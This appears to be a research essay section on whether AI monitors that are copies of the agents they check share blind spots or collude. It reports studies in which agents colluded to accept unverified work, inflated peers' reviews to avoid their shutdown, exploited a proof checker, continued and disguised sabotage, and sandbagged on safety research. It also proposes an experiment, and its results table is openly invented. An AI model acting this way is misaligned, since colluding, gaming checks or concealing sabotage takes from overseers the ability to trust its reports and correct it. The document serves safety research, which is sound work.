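A second instance might leave the first one's false negative uncorrected to protect the first instance, or because the same bad argument convinces them both. Instances can make the same mistakes without colluding, and these shared mistakes determine how much two honest instances would both miss.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

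Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction m of the flaws in a study. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of flaws, both miss 4 percent when their misses are independent, 12 percent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 percent when their misses are identical, which is no better than using one reviewer.

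The problem is worse when an agent's monitor is a copy of it, because the agent has usually fixed the mistakes it noticed. The monitor mostly sees flaws that the agent missed, and it misses each of those with probability m + ρ(1 − m). With m at 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 percent. A developer that tested the monitor on unrelated mistakes would expect it to catch 80 percent of flaws, but it would catch only 40 percent of those the agent missed.

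An experiment with planted flaws gives a rough idea of the size of the correlation. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, scored people and AI models on how many of 33 flaws they identified, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1 percent with one audit and 45.5 percent with two combined, GPT-6 Astra scored 32.6 and 42.4 percent, and people scored 21.9 and 33.9 percent. If we treat these scores as detection rates, the formula implies a correlation of about 0.64 for Fable 5.1, 0.55 for Astra and 0.3 for two different people. Two independent audits by Fable 5.1 would have found about 60 percent of the flaws.

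Human auditors' misses are also correlated, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find and all the human auditors of a given study received the same AI-written audits. So only part of the correlation between the models' misses comes from using one model twice. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 33 flaws.

### Judges that favor similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' errors are and whether the similarity affects how models judge one another. Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of them by chance. An earlier measure, error consistency, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

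(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91 percent of the questions, their error consistency would be 0.5. When two models have the same accuracy, their error consistency equals ρ in the formula above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They then had nine models grade other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The more a model's errors resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, but a significant relationship remained for every judge after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked correct 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67 percent of those from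 Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

A shared blind spot would produce the same scores as favoritism. A judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct no matter which model gave it. The questions also had definite answers, whereas a monitor of research has to weigh methods and evidence.

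Using a monitor from another company may help less than the developer hopes. Among the 130 models Goel and colleagues studied, the errors of the more accurate ones were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. All of these models are from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may have changed.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The results suggest that a model supervising another may inflate the other's performance review if it thinks a poor one could get that model shut down. What happens to a model after a review has no bearing on how good its work was, so leniency explains this result better than shared ignorance does.

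This is closer to the relationship between a monitor and a research agent than most of the available evidence, because one model had to assess another. A developer could avoid telling the monitor what happens to agents that get bad reports, though a capable model might guess. Supervisors also don't always side with the models they supervise. *LH-DECEPTION* gave 11 models the roles of worker and supervisor over long series of tasks, and deception by the worker consistently reduced the supervisor's trust.

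### Ten rounds of checking each other's work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, 2026) studies pairs of agents that check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reanalyzes its published records. In each of ten episodes, two instances of a model each solve a task, such as checking code for a bug, and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything.

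The pair earns more by breaking the rule. It gets 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues went on to train, solved about 87 percent of its tasks, so accepting the other agent's work earned about 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it, as the rule required, earned about 1.3. After each episode, the agents find out whether their verdicts were right and write private notes, which they can read in later episodes.

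The agents never colluded in the first episode. But across ten models, 93.6 percent of runs had at least one episode in which both agents accepted without the log. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that this happened in 66 percent of all episodes. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored, the rate ranged from 14 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 85 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82 percent of episodes.

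Models differed in how they came to collude. In 90 percent of runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the agents openly agreed to accept each other's work. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually accepted first and earned the reward, and the other then followed (62.5 percent). With Claude Opus 4.6, the two agents usually each decided to ignore the rule without discussing it (68 percent).

A developer that read only the messages would catch the Gemini agents but miss most of the Claude ones, while the private notes would reveal both. All 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting such work wrote a note of this kind, it accepted the work in the next episode 97.2 percent of the time. It never did so after writing any other kind of note.

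When Shi, Zhang and Yang changed the reward so that agents earned it simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero. Rzeczpospolita explains the drop by saying that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving a more important goal, judging the work correctly. If that is right, they weren't colluding just to earn points or to protect each other. Other models have responded to cruder incentives. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, six of seven models submitted harmful code when the experiment rewarded it, while GPT-5 largely refused.

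In Luo and colleagues' runs with the untrained Qwen model, agents accepted 72.5 percent of the work they reviewed. About 14 percent of the accepted work was wrong, compared with about 13 percent of all the work, so the developer would have learned nothing about quality from an approval.

### When one partner is new

Shi, Zhang and Yang's agents were equals that did their own work and reviewed each other's, earned rewards together, and remembered every earlier episode. A typical monitor only reviews, gets no share of the agent's reward, and has no history with the agent when it sees each trajectory, so it is more like a newcomer than a longtime partner.

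Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested newcomers in the same game, though with shorter conversations. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs that had begun to collude, 15 for each of three models, and changed one condition at a time. After a notice that the rewards had ended, pairs still colluded in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6 Luna, 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never had a reward did not collude.

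When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh instance of the same model and ended the rewards, the remaining agent still accepted most of the work it reviewed, but the newcomer never accepted any. So having the same weights as a colluding partner was not enough to make an agent collude. When the rewards continued, newcomers at first rejected work but soon learned to accept it, and collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs with a different model as the newcomer.

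Cahyono also lifted the message limit, so that agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding partners had learned to skip a check they couldn't carry out, but when they could see that the work was bad, they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This is the best evidence in these experiments against the idea that agents cover for each other out of loyalty.

The results are encouraging for a monitor with no memory of earlier cases and no reward for approving. But the newcomers had a clear rule to follow, and a missing log was obvious. A monitor that has to decide whether a study's test questions were too easy has no comparable rule.

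A developer could also recreate the conditions for collusion by accident. Suppose it tells a monitor to approve a trajectory only after reading all of it, but some trajectories are too long to read. If the monitor remembers earlier cases, and the developer keeps telling it that the work it rejected was fine, it may learn to approve work it hasn't read. This fits Drexler's view that repeated dealings make collusion easier. The pressure to approve unread work also grows as agents improve, because a cautious monitor rejects good work more often.

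Penalties for approving bad work are an unreliable remedy, as Luo and colleagues show. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. An agent without the log then does better to reject only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

With p at 87 percent, the extra penalty has to be over 11 points. At 95 percent, it has to be over 36.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on whether the agent had the log, instead of adding a penalty. An agent without the log lost a point for accepting work, even if the work was correct, and lost nothing for rejecting it. An agent with the log earned a point for judging the work correctly and lost one for judging it wrongly. Collusion fell from 65 percent of episodes to 1 percent, with no detectable loss of ability on the tasks.

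When paired with an untrained agent, the trained model still accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 69 percent for its partner. So a little extra training can make a reviewer behave very differently from another instance of the same model. But this training depends on a program that can check whether the log arrived, and no program can check whether a monitor had good enough reasons to approve a fuzzy study.

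### A hundred copies and one loophole

Instances of one model don't always side with each other when they are rivals. *Can AI agents police each other* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. They could post on a public board, message one another, and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating.

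The agents had solved 37 of the problems when one of them found a weakness in the program that checked submissions. Its fake proofs went into the library, where other agents could study them, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. The fake proofs passed because the program didn't fully check that they proved the intended statement. Someone still has to confirm this when a computer checks a proof.

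Nine percent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5 percent cheated after first holding back. But 24 percent objected by warning others, filing bug reports, suggesting fixes, and in some cases stopping work in protest. The remaining 62 percent never noticed. Among the agents that knew about the cheating, more opposed it than joined in, by 24 to 14. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents could not remove a fake proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behavior recurred in independent runs.

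All the agents had the same weights and the same instructions about cheating, yet some cheated, some reported the weakness, and some did both. Their experiences seem to explain part of the difference. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that some agents decided the threat of punishment was a bluff after they saw fake proofs succeed, while others gave up on honest work after losing problem after problem to cheaters.

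This is good news for a developer that uses several copies as monitors, provided the copies differ. But monitors that read the same record have had the same experience, so they may differ much less than DeepMind's agents did. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from a particular situation might be correlated across instances.

DeepMind's agents also had a reason to report one another. Only the first agent to solve a problem got credit for it, so every fake proof took away an honest agent's chance at credit. One of the most active objectors discovered the fraud after losing a difficult problem. A monitor loses nothing if the research agent cheats. But reporting is a monitor's job, and nobody had asked these agents to police the others.

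Agents may be less likely to object when they have more to gain from helping one another. Clark reports that in June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, mainly to pool answers to a web research task. This incident and the July attack on Hugging Face show that agents will cooperate to cheat on a task, but in neither case was an agent assigned to review the others.

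### Willingness to sabotage research

An instance can cover for sabotage only if another instance commits it. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute placed four Claude models in 297 simulated situations as research agents inside an AI company. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found no unprompted sabotage by any of the models, including when the research threatened the tested model's own continued operation.

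This makes frequent sabotage unlikely in situations like these, but rare sabotage could have gone unseen. A model that sabotaged 1 study in 200 would have about a 23 percent chance of sabotaging none in 297 independent runs.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. A separate model wrote the beginning of a run in which an agent was undermining the research, and the tested model then took over. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. According to UK AISI's blog post about the tests, when Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had discussed, it disguised what it was doing in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

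Much like a monitor, a model in this test sees evidence of sabotage and can reveal it or help conceal it. But the models rarely recognized that they hadn't written the beginning of the run. The test may therefore show whether a model sticks to decisions it believes it made earlier, more than whether it would protect another instance. Cahyono's agents also kept accepting unverified work as long as their own record showed them doing so.

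All four models could reliably distinguish the simulated situations from real use when asked. This weakens the finding of no unprompted sabotage, because a model that wanted to sabotage research would have good reason to behave well in a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is a saboteur. If a saboteur would reveal itself in the tests 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 percent. The chance would fall only to about 9 percent if a saboteur usually recognized the tests and so revealed itself just 10 percent of the time.

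In the continuation test, a model's awareness of being tested could bias the result in either direction. The model might correct the sabotage because it thinks someone is watching, or continue it because it thinks the exercise has no real consequences. Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued the sabotage, also showed notably more unprompted awareness of being tested. Its perfect score may be due to good behavior, recognizing the test, or both.

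Other evidence is less reassuring. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which OpenAI documented that models had withheld help in its internal safety research without disclosing that they were doing so. GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than similar tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the agent stated an intention to withhold help.

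If Astra held back deliberately, this was sandbagging, but the gap alone doesn't show that it did. Either way, a monitor running on Astra might have the same tendency and put less effort into reviewing safety research, just as the agent put less effort into doing it. Neither would need to know about the other or want to help it.

### How to test an agent and its copy

None of these experiments had a model check research that another instance of itself had sabotaged and then compared what the model noticed with what it reported. Researchers could do this by giving the same research records to several monitors, some running on the same model as the research agent and others on a different one. Within each group, they would tell some monitors that the agent was a copy of them and the rest that it was another model. The table gives invented results for the share of sabotage that monitors report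 in each of the four combinations.

| Monitor | Told that the agent is a copy | Told that the agent is another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the agent | 50% | 60% |
| Different model | 78% | 80% |

When both monitors believe the agent is a different model from themselves, the copy of the agent reports 20 percentage points less sabotage than the other model does. Differences in blind spots or general ability could explain this gap, so the researchers would also need to compare the two models on a third model's work. Believing that the agent is a copy lowers reporting by 10 points for the actual copy and 2 points for the other model. The 8-point difference suggests leniency that depends on the monitor really being a copy. The true effect could be larger, because a monitor might recognize a copy's style whatever the researchers told it.

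Detecting the drop from 60 to 50 percent would take about 385 reviews in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier for success rates. Detecting the 8-point difference between the two drops would take about 1,000 in each of the four groups. Reading the very long transcripts in METR's investigation cost roughly $300 per review, and at that rate 4,000 reviews would cost $1.2 million. Shorter records would be much cheaper to review, and having every group review the same records should reduce the number of reviews needed.

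The researchers could then repeat the test with monitors that have a memory of earlier cases, or that are told a bad report could get the agent shut down. Cahyono's results and the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study suggest that these conditions could matter more than shared weights alone. Each version of the test should also include honest studies, to measure false alarms.

Some of the records could come from agents that misbehaved without being told to, such as those in Epoch AI's October study that repeated training runs to get better scores. A monitor would be less likely to recognize a genuine record as a test.

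Current models may have no hidden aim that would lead two instances to collude. If so, researchers would learn little from the test about models that do. To study such models, they could train one to prefer a harmless result, such as one of two equally good training methods coming out ahead. One instance would compare the methods while another monitored the comparison. The researchers could repeat this with a monitor trained to prefer the other method and with one that has no preference. If only the monitor that shared the agent's preference failed to report a biased comparison, and it could identify the same bias in a neutral exercise, that would be good evidence that a shared aim can lead a monitor to keep quiet about bias without any messages, memory or reward.
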